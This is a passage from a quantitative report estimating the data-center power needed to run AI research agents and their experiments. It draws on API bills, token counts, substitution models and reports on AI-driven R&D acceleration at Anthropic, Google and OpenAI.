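OpenAI's cost is lower because API prices include its profit. If its gross margin is 50%, the median researcher's agents would use about 6 H100e and 9 kW. A lower rental price would raise the estimate. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $600 pays for 17 H100e, so 12.5 is an upper limit only if OpenAI pays at least $2 per H100e-hour.

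API prices also rise with speed. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes 100 coding agents that Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent software OpenClaw, ran for a month. Each cost about $13,000 in "Fast Mode" and would have cost about $3,000 without it. At $2 per H100e-hour, that is 9 H100e and 13 kW per agent with Fast Mode, or 2.1 H100e and 3 kW without it. Faster service needs more hardware per token because batches are smaller, but the price difference may be larger than the hardware difference.

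Steinberger's agents seem to have been doing typical coding work. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. This is close to the median of 88,000 that Quilici and colleagues found.

### Why spending gives a higher figure than tokens

Even the slower service comes to 3 kW per agent, while the token method gave at most 1.9 kW. The gap is wider in a direct comparison for a single model. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, with 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. The same $300 would rent a GB200 for 59 hours at $2 per H100e-hour. At the 1,800 tokens per second in the table, the chip would generate about 380 million tokens in that time, 15 times as many as $300 buys through the API.

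If Kimi K2.6 sells for close to its cost, profit can't explain this. Its provider's chips must generate far fewer tokens than a well-tuned, fully loaded rack, perhaps because they are older or because demand varies through the day. The token method is therefore best used to set a lower limit on power, and the spending method an upper limit. A lab that wants its agents to respond quickly at the busiest hour needs spare chips, so its power requirement is probably well above the lower limit.

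### From one researcher to a whole lab

Multiplying the median by the number of researchers gives too low a total, because the heaviest users account for most of the spending. If a tenth of OpenAI's researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average is at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940,

even if the other half use nothing. The average could be much higher. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern for quantities that vary by large multiples, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply an average of about $3,800.

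| Assumed average per researcher per day | H100e for 1,000 researchers | IT power on H100s (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (the median) | 12,500 | 18 |
| $940 (lowest possible average) | 19,600 | 28 |
| $3,800 (lognormal) | 79,000 | 115 |

All three rows use API prices, so if those prices include a 50% margin, the estimates should be halved. For 2,000 researchers, the last two rows come to about 39,000 and 158,000 H100e, or 2% to 9% of the 1.74 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. AI 2027 guessed that a leading company would use 4% of its compute to run research agents in 2026, which falls within this range.

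### Comparing an AI researcher with a brain

Before agents did useful research, forecasters had no bills to work from. Some assumed instead that an AI worker would need about as much computation as a human brain:

power = workers × FLOP/s per worker ÷ FLOP/s per chip × watts per chip.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. With H100s running at their full rated speed, one AI worker would need about 50,500 chips and 73 MW at the lower estimate, or 734 MW at the higher one. Half a gigawatt would support at most seven workers.

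They thought it 80% likely that the computation an AI worker needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. On H100s, that range corresponds to between 7 kW and 7,300 GW per worker. They expected computer hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient within 15 years, and gave a 16% chance that the computation for one human-equivalent worker would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043.

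AI 2027 also used the brain as a reference point, but treated it as equivalent to a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token. At 2 FLOP per parameter and 10 tokens per second, such a model needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, five million times less than the lower figure from 2023.

Later systems needed much less computing power than the 2023 estimate. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The median researcher's spending could buy 12.5 H100e, with a combined rated speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 1/4,000 of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

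The comparison isn't entirely fair to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who were estimating the needs of an AI that could do nearly all valuable human work. OpenAI's agents still depend on people. More than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But for estimating only how much power research agents use, token counts and bills are now much better evidence than the brain.

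### What counts as one AI researcher

A claim that a lab has 1,000 AI researchers could refer to copies of a model, workdays or finished tasks, and the power needed can differ severalfold between these meanings. If each running copy draws 2 kW, 1,000 copies running around the clock need 2 MW. A thousand eight-hour workdays per day take only 333 copies running continuously, or 0.67 MW. The power needed to finish 1,000 tasks a day, each of which would take a person a day, depends on the agents' speed and reliability. If each attempt takes two hours and half of the attempts succeed, a finished task takes four agent-hours on average, so the lab needs 167 copies and 0.33 MW.

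By OpenAI's count, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents launched. That is about one agent per researcher running day and night. AI 2027's guess for 2024 was 16 minutes of generation per employee per day.

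Runtime is a poor measure of both output and power. An agent that watches a training run may generate little text for hours, and OpenAI found that monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew notably this year. Dividing the average of at least $940 per researcher by 24.8 agent-hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour at API prices, about twice what Steinberger's agents cost in Fast Mode. OpenAI's agents may use larger models or do more work per hour, which a count of agent-hours doesn't show.

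Large efforts on a single problem are easier to describe by the number of AI copies running. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, 440 years.

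The power the run needed depends on which figure per agent is closest.

| Basis for power per agent | Power per agent | 10,000 agents (MW) | Energy over 88 hours (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s | 39 W | 0.39 | 34 |
| Top of the token method's range for GPT-5.5 | 1.9 kW | 19 | 1,700 |
| Steinberger's agents without Fast Mode | 3 kW | 30 | 2,600 |
| Steinberger's agents in Fast Mode | 13 kW | 130 | 11,400 |

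The estimate in the top row is almost certainly too low, since OpenAI would have used one of its best models on such a problem. Even the estimate in the bottom row is 7% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The run was equivalent to about 100 agents working continuously for a year.

### How quickly the power per agent is falling

An estimate of power per agent soon goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agentic inference uses an index that, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The ratio of the two growth figures implies that each H100e can run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If the number of H100e per watt also grew by 40%, each watt could run 2.5 times as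 many agents, and an agent that needed 500 W would now need 200 W.

The next chips may bring a larger change. In its own tests on coding-agent sessions, Nvidia found that Vera Rubin generated up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed this result, which applies at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which older chips probably have to use small batches. The gain also depends on the model. In the same kind of test, the GB300's advantage over the H200 was up to 15-fold for DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80-fold for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

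Demand has recently grown much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI found in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, was doubling about every month. At the lowest possible average use per researcher for August, the agents of 1,000 researchers would need 28 MW of H100s. Six more doublings would bring that to 1.8 GW, nearly all the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Growth at this rate can't last long unless agents come to need much less power.

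## Whether more AI researchers need more experiment compute

AI agents that do research also need compute to test their ideas. The power for both is

research power = agent power × (1 + R),

where R is the ratio of experiment power to agent power. If agents can replace most experiments with better thinking, R is close to zero, and an effort with 50 MW of agents needs little more than 50 MW. If every idea needs an expensive test, R could be 10, and the same effort needs 550 MW. Nobody has measured R for a lab where agents do most of the research, so an estimate has to come from economic models, arguments about how research works, and a few recent reports from AI companies.

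### The substitution formula

Economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula to describe how well one input can replace another:

output = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

For AI research, output is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labor, whether human or AI. K and L are both set to 1 today, so today's pace is also 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labor.

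The answer depends mostly on ρ. At ρ = 1, labor can fully replace compute. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α), and more labor always helps but with diminishing returns. When ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

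Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of compute and unlimited labor, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero, and output approaches

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32.

Progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as today, however many agents the lab runs, and it approaches that limit slowly. Ten times the labor makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and 1,000 times the labor makes it 10 times as fast. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that the limit would be 2 if ρ were −1 and 1,024 if ρ were −0.1.

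The limit is just as sensitive to α, which Davidson holds at 0.5. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is about 410 if α is 0.3 and 6 if α is 0.7.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

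This baseline model gave σ = 2.58, or ρ = 0.61, which means that labor can easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and estimated σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless they got more experiments near that size.

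The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth, wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a lab buys 100 times as much compute. Its compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a 10-fold change in relative price, so σ = 2. Now suppose training runs have also become 100 times as large. A near-frontier experiment then costs 10 times as much, and the lab runs the same number of them. It has not replaced any experiments with labor despite the higher price, so σ = 0.

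Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The alternative model depends on variation in the number of near-frontier experiments, but this assumption holds that number fixed, which pushes the model toward σ = 0. The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, since final training runs took only about 9% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

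The baseline model has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to it changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if the model were right.

The table shows what different values of σ mean for power. The last column assumes that a lab starts with equal power for experiments and agents, that agents then need only a tenth of the compute for the same work, and that the lab divides its power optimally. Under the formula, the optimal ratio of experiment power to agent power is multiplied by 10^(1−σ).

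| Basis | ρ | σ | Greatest speed-up with fixed compute (α = 0.5) | Experiment power to agent power after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | −∞ | 0 | none | 10:1 |
| An estimate for US manufacturing | −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 1.9:1 |
| Davidson's lower value | −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 1.5:1 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 0 | 1 | no limit | 1:1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, baseline | 0.61 | 2.58 | no limit | 1:38 |

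As agents need less compute, the baseline result implies that a lab should put nearly all its power into running them, while the frontier-experiments result implies that it should put the power saved into experiments. Each H100e could run about 1.8 times as many agents in 2026 as a year earlier, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes four years. If training runs keep growing during that time, near-frontier experiments will grow with them, so a lab will need still more power under the frontier-experiments model.

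### Is compute the binding limit?

People who expect compute to limit automated research point out that machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they try it. A lab with a million agents could choose its experiments better and waste less compute, but it would still have to wait for results. New ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last.

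Epoch AI makes this argument with the formula, using the manufacturing estimate of σ = 0.7 in the table. If AI research resembles manufacturing, unlimited labor would make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, so nearly all of them imply fairly low limits on the speedup.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure what happens when a company hires more workers, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their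 median guess was six times.

Factories also need time to reorganize around a larger workforce, so long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. Fast agents might reorganize a lab within weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better software around an existing model.

Better algorithms would also help, because a lab that can train a given model with half the compute can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. People who think near-frontier experiments are the constraint reply that the largest training runs grow at the same time. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress.

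That answer is weaker if the progress came from techniques that work best at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of such techniques. Small experiments could easily miss them, so a lab looking for more would still need large experiments.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and argues that the exact value matters little at first. But with 1,000 times the labor, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, so the difference is large at a scale a lab could plausibly reach. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI research could raise effective training compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, by a factor of 100,000 within a year on existing hardware.

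A commenter on Davidson's post illustrates a more basic problem with the formula by imagining a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. Someone there could set K and L to 1 and conclude that billions of brilliant researchers would make progress only a few times faster. But real labs are far more than a few times faster than that one researcher would be. The limit therefore depends on how scarce compute is at the starting point, and a ρ borrowed from manufacturing doesn't measure that scarcity.

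### The slow-company thought experiment

Without using a formula, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company with one that has less labor and one that has far more, all with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
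| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Like today's, after rapid hiring | All among the world's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They finish their work in one calendar year, but that year gives them 50 years of thinking time, so the chips are slow relative to their thinking.

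Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, because 800 people can hardly plan good experiments for 500 million chips in a week. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. If cutting labor slows progress that much, adding a similar amount should speed it up by at least a similar factor, and the essay's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects only a small speed-up has to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where more labor stops helping.

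One possible explanation is that companies already balance their spending on researchers and compute. By analogy, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat crop, but one with 100 times the usual water would gain little. According to the essay, however, AI research has kept advancing while the compute available for it grew by more than seven orders of magnitude, so the two inputs don't have to stay balanced within a narrow range. In the comments, a critic objects that individual experiments also grew larger over that period. Researchers probably couldn't have developed tool use or reasoning models however many experiments they ran on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

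The thought experiment is good evidence against a very low limit on the speed-up, but it cannot show how large the speed-up would be, because SlowCorp's performance is a guess. Its assumption that the automated company spends a fifth of its compute on running AI researchers is more useful here. That leaves at most four-fifths for experiments, a ratio of 4:1. The company has 10 million H100s and runs 10 million copies, so each copy gets a fifth of an H100, or about 290 W of IT power. This is near the lower end of the 150 W to 1.9 kW range estimated from token counts for a leading model.

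### What Anthropic and Google have reported

AI labs have now used agents enough that outsiders can look for a speed-up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The main public measurement, an index of benchmark scores, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

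METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But compute for training and compute for experiments can grow at different rates, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably did contribute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

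software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

If labor and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI's direct contribution. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from its records, so the argument is weaker if chips were scarce or expensive enough to keep the lab from expanding its experiments.

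Public evidence can't settle whether more AI researchers need more experiment compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's total computing capacity grew almost sixfold in 2025, so its R&D compute very likely grew too, but this does not show whether R&D compute grew faster than in earlier years.

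*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents need few experiments, which would imply lower power demand, or whether Anthropic expects to have plenty of compute, which would imply higher demand.

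METR's result can also be used to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because training compute also contributes and has not sped up. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute has not sped up either, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas are getting harder to find, so Cotra suggests the figure is now around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

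This match provides little evidence about ρ, and so little support for Cotra's formula. With α = 0.5, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labor at ρ = 0, 12 times at ρ = −0.2 and 22 times at ρ = −0.4. Staff reports are too imprecise to distinguish the first two, and if experiment compute rose in step with labor, tripling both would have been enough. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain requires AI help to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay considered that very unlikely for Anthropic's models at the time.

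By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists as a main finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Google credited the model's above-trend performance partly to more compute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

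In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could matter a great deal without yet speeding up overall progress, so the interview doesn't necessarily contradict the October report.

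The two labs may differ because Anthropic's agents are better, because it uses them more, or because the companies measure progress differently. Google's result is consistent with compute still limiting progress, but also with its agents not yet adding much labor. METR's result makes the lowest limits on how much extra labor can speed up progress less likely. At ρ = −1 and α = 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double the pace of algorithmic progress, which is the bottom of the range Cotra needs, so Anthropic would also have had to increase its experiment compute to reach that range.

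### A range for the ratio

If a lab can move power freely between agents and experiments, the best split under the Cobb–Douglas formula gives each use power in proportion to its exponent. With Tadepalli's exponents, and agents doing all the research labor, the ratio of experiment power to agent power is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.8:1. Cotra's equal weights give 1:1.

These ratios hold only if twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, but large teams duplicate effort and have to coordinate. *Slow corporations* assumes that when a workforce grows from 4,000 to 200,000, useful labor rises only with the number of workers to the power of 0.3. The effective exponent on agents then falls to 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165, and the best ratio rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.165 = 2.7:1.

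| Basis | Experiment power to agent power |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's exponents, no loss from larger teams | 0.8:1 |
| Cotra's equal weights | 1:1 |
| Tadepalli's exponents, large loss from larger teams | 2.7:1 |
| *Slow corporations*, automated company | at most 4:1 |
| AI 2027, forecast for late 2027 | 5.8:1 |
| OpenAI, rough estimate for 2026 | 5:1 to 25:1 |

The OpenAI row compares the 39,000 to 158,000 H100e for the agents of 2,000 researchers in August 2026 with the rest of the roughly one million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for R&D outside final training runs. The dates don't match, and some of the million H100e went to generating data. People also still did much of the thinking at OpenAI, and their thinking used no data center power. As agents take over that work, their share of the power should rise.

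When agents do most of the research, a reasonable ratio of experiment power to agent power is 1:1 to 6:1, with 3:1 as a single working value. Agents using 100 MW would then need 100 to 600 MW for experiments, bringing the total to 200 to 700 MW of IT power, excluding final training runs. The lower end is based on exponents that researchers chose by judgment, and the upper end on AI 2027's guess about how a company would divide its compute. For a lab where people still lead the research, a ratio above 5:1 is more realistic.

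The range should not be used with the lowest estimates of agent power. At 39 W per agent, even a 6:1 ratio would give 10,000 agents only 2.3 MW for experiments. That is about 1,600 H100s, or one for every six agents, compared with perhaps 500 H100e for each researcher at OpenAI. When agents use so little power, it is better to estimate the number and size of their experiments directly.

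## Testing the half-gigawatt estimate for a large research effort

It is unclear who first estimated that a large AI research effort needs half a gigawatt, or what the estimate assumed about agents, training runs and cooling, so it is best treated as a round number to test. We can test it by adding up the power that the parts of such an effort need, and by comparing it with the data center capacity that AI companies have and plan to build.

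Discussions of AI policy sometimes use smaller projects as examples. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. One reply in the discussion of this scenario gives the example of a secret project with "say, 100k GPUs" (AI chips) that gets within a few years of fully automating AI research. If the chips were GB200s, they would need 209 MW of IT power, or 251 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, so half a gigawatt of facility power could supply about two such projects.

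### Adding up the parts

Adding a possible final training run to the power for agents and experiments gives

IT power = agents × power per agent × (1 + R) + training run,

where R is again the ratio of experiment power to agent power. The three cases in the table all use an R of 3 and 2 kW per agent. Two kilowatts is just above the highest token-based estimate for a leading model and below the 3 kW implied by Peter Steinberger's bill for slower service. The training runs last 100 days on GB200s, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

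| Case | Agents running at once | Agent power (MW) | Experiment power (MW) | Final training run | Training power (MW) | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 20 | 60 | none | 0 | 80 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 100 | 300 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 121 | 521 |
| Large | 200,000 | 400 | 1,200 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 604 | 2,204 |

The small case uses as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem but runs them all year, for about 100 times as many agent-hours. The agents use an existing model, so the effort needs no training run. It needs less than a fifth of the half-gigawatt estimate.

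The middle case needs close to 500 MW of IT power, including a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. Without that run, it needs 400 MW of IT power, or 480 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. The half-gigawatt estimate therefore fits the middle case either as IT power with the training run or as facility power without it.

The large case needs more than four times as much power. Its training run alone needs more than half a gigawatt, and is about as large as the largest run at the end of 2026 would be if recent growth has continued.

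AI 2027's scenario for late 2027 is even larger. The leading company has 10 GW and uses 6.1 GW of it for three purposes: 0.6 GW to run agents, 3.5 GW for experiments and 2 GW for training runs. AI 2027 projected that the company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so the scenario's scale is plausible, though the late-2027 date may be unrealistic.

### How many agents half a gigawatt supports

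The middle case is close to 500 MW because it assumes 50,000 agents, but a "large" effort could just as well have 10,000 or 200,000. Calculating how many agents 500 MW of IT power supports is more informative, and the table does this for an effort without a final training run.

| Power per agent | Basis | Agents at R = 1 | Agents at R = 3 | Agents at R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 kW | Lowest token-based estimate for a leading model | 1,670,000 | 833,000 | 476,000 |
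| 2 kW | Value used in the three cases | 125,000 | 62,500 | 35,700 |
| 3 kW | Steinberger's agents without Fast Mode | 83,300 | 41,700 | 23,800 |
| 13 kW | Steinberger's agents in Fast Mode | 19,200 | 9,600 | 5,500 |

The first row is hard to believe for research because, at R = 1, each agent would have 150 W for its experiments, enough to power less than a fifth of an H100e on GB200s. The other rows still range from 5,500 to 125,000 agents, so we can infer very little about the size of an effort's workforce from the fact that it needs half a gigawatt.

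The estimate depends even more on how much compute each agent gets for experiments. In the middle case, 300 MW of GB200s provides 363,000 H100e, or about seven for each agent. OpenAI had perhaps 500 H100e for each researcher at the end of 2025. If each agent needed that many, its experiments would use 413 kW, and half a gigawatt would support only about 1,200 agents.

Seven H100e per agent could still be enough, since one agent does not replace one researcher. An agent may spend hours reading code or watching another agent's run, and several agents may work on the same experiment. The middle case matches OpenAI's level of experimentation if about 70 agents share one researcher's experiments, though nobody has shown that this number is right.

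Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises the more basic objection that agents take chips away from experiments. If research is limited by compute for experiments, and an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a lab should run no copies of the AI.

In the middle case, shutting down the agents would free 100 MW for experiments, raising their power from 300 to 400 MW. The agents are therefore worth their power only if they make experiment compute at least a third more productive. That seems achievable, because agents can improve experiments even without having better ideas than people, for example by fixing bugs or stopping failed runs early. The objection is stronger at R = 1, where the agents would have to make experiment compute twice as productive.

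Inference Magazine also makes a very rough guess that AI labs use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. With those shares, a company with 1.25 GW would use half a gigawatt for research and development (375 MW for training and 125 MW for experiments) without running any AI researchers. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 took far less than 30% of its compute.

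### Whether the training run fits

A lab can often fit a final training run into its existing power by postponing other work. The middle case's run uses 121 MW for 100 days, which averages 33 MW over a year. If the lab cut the power for experiments from 300 MW to 179 MW during those 100 days, the whole effort would never need more than 400 MW. A run of this size therefore adds little to the estimate if some experiments can wait.

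The training run in the large case would use all 500 MW for 121 days, so the lab would have to stop its agents and experiments for a third of the year. Anthropic expected frontier training to need 5 GW data centers in 2028, ten times the estimate. Half a gigawatt can support a research effort that uses an existing model or trains a modest one, but it probably can't support training the largest models of 2028.

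### Comparing the estimate with OpenAI

OpenAI's total capacity was 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. R&D took about 74% of its compute spending in 2024, and the same share of its capacity is 0.44 GW. At the end of 2025, a 64% share for R&D comes to 1.2 GW. Half a gigawatt was therefore about right for all the research at a leading lab in early 2025, but less than half of the estimated requirement by the end of that year.

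In computing capacity, half a gigawatt of GB200s exceeds the whole of OpenAI at the end of 2024, with 605,000 H100e compared with 384,000.

OpenAI has also stated a plan in chips. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, running on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". If this means 200,000 to 500,000 GB200s, they need

200,000 × 2,090 W = 418 MW to 500,000 × 2,090 W = 1,045 MW

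of IT power. The same number of H100s would need 291 to 727 MW. These power figures are arithmetic from the number of chips and do not come from OpenAI. Half a gigawatt of IT power corresponds to 239,000 GB200s, near the bottom of the range.

In his statement, Altman did not specify whether the GPUs would run only the agents or their experiments as well. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built the intern. Judging by their use at API prices, agents for 2,000 researchers would have needed the equivalent of about 15,000 to 62,000 GB200s in August. That is well short of hundreds of thousands, so the plan probably either included experiments or assumed much heavier use. With R = 3, the upper figure becomes about 250,000 GB200s and 520 MW, which is close to half a gigawatt, but the lower figure gives only about 130 MW.

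### What half a gigawatt costs

In Epoch AI's cost model, half a gigawatt of IT power costs about $19 billion, of which $13 billion is for servers and networking. The table scales some other figures to half a gigawatt. The Colossus row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 278 MW of IT power for the site, and the next two rows convert chip counts to power at 1,453 W per H100 and 2,090 W per Blackwell chip.

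| Source | Original figure | Cost of 500 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, Colossus in March 2025 | $7 billion, hardware only | $12.6 billion |
| Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, H100 system | $4–5 billion for 100,000 chips | $14–17 billion |
| Nesov, Blackwell system | $22–35 billion for 400,000–500,000 chips | $13–17 billion |
| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) | $35–60 billion per gigawatt | $17.5–30 billion |

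The figures agree fairly well, but their sources are not all independent. The last row uses data from Epoch AI and Nvidia, and if its gigawatt is facility power, 500 MW of IT power would cost more. The hardware cost of Colossus is a better check because it comes from a separate dataset, and it almost matches the $13 billion in Epoch AI's model.

Hardware may have become more expensive since then. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab ordered 5,000 B300 chips for $471.7 million in May 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Neolab compute 2028*. If a B300 needs about as much power as a GB300, the order would need 11 MW, and half a gigawatt at the same price would cost $21 billion. A single small order is weak evidence, and its price may cover services as well as chips.

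Running costs are small compared with construction costs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts them at about $1 billion a year for a gigawatt, so half a gigawatt would cost about $0.5 billion a year to run. Over five years, that adds about $2.5 billion to a construction cost of about $19 billion.

A lab can also rent. Half a gigawatt of GB200s at $1.50 per H100e-hour costs

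605,000 × $1.50 × 8,760 hours = $7.9 billion a year.

At the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the bill would be $24 billion a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the site's construction cost. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At the lower price, half a gigawatt would take 16% of that budget.

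### Which organizations have half a gigawatt

Epoch AI lists five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Each uses more than half a gigawatt of data center power or has a parent company that owns that much.

| Organization | IT power (GW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 | OpenAI's estimate for the end of 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 1.6 | Epoch AI's estimate of 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, converted at the average for recent TPUs |
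| Anthropic | about 1.4 | OpenAI's memo about the end of 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 1.2 | Colossus 2 now, including the part it rents out |
| Meta | at least 0.7 | The Prometheus site alone |

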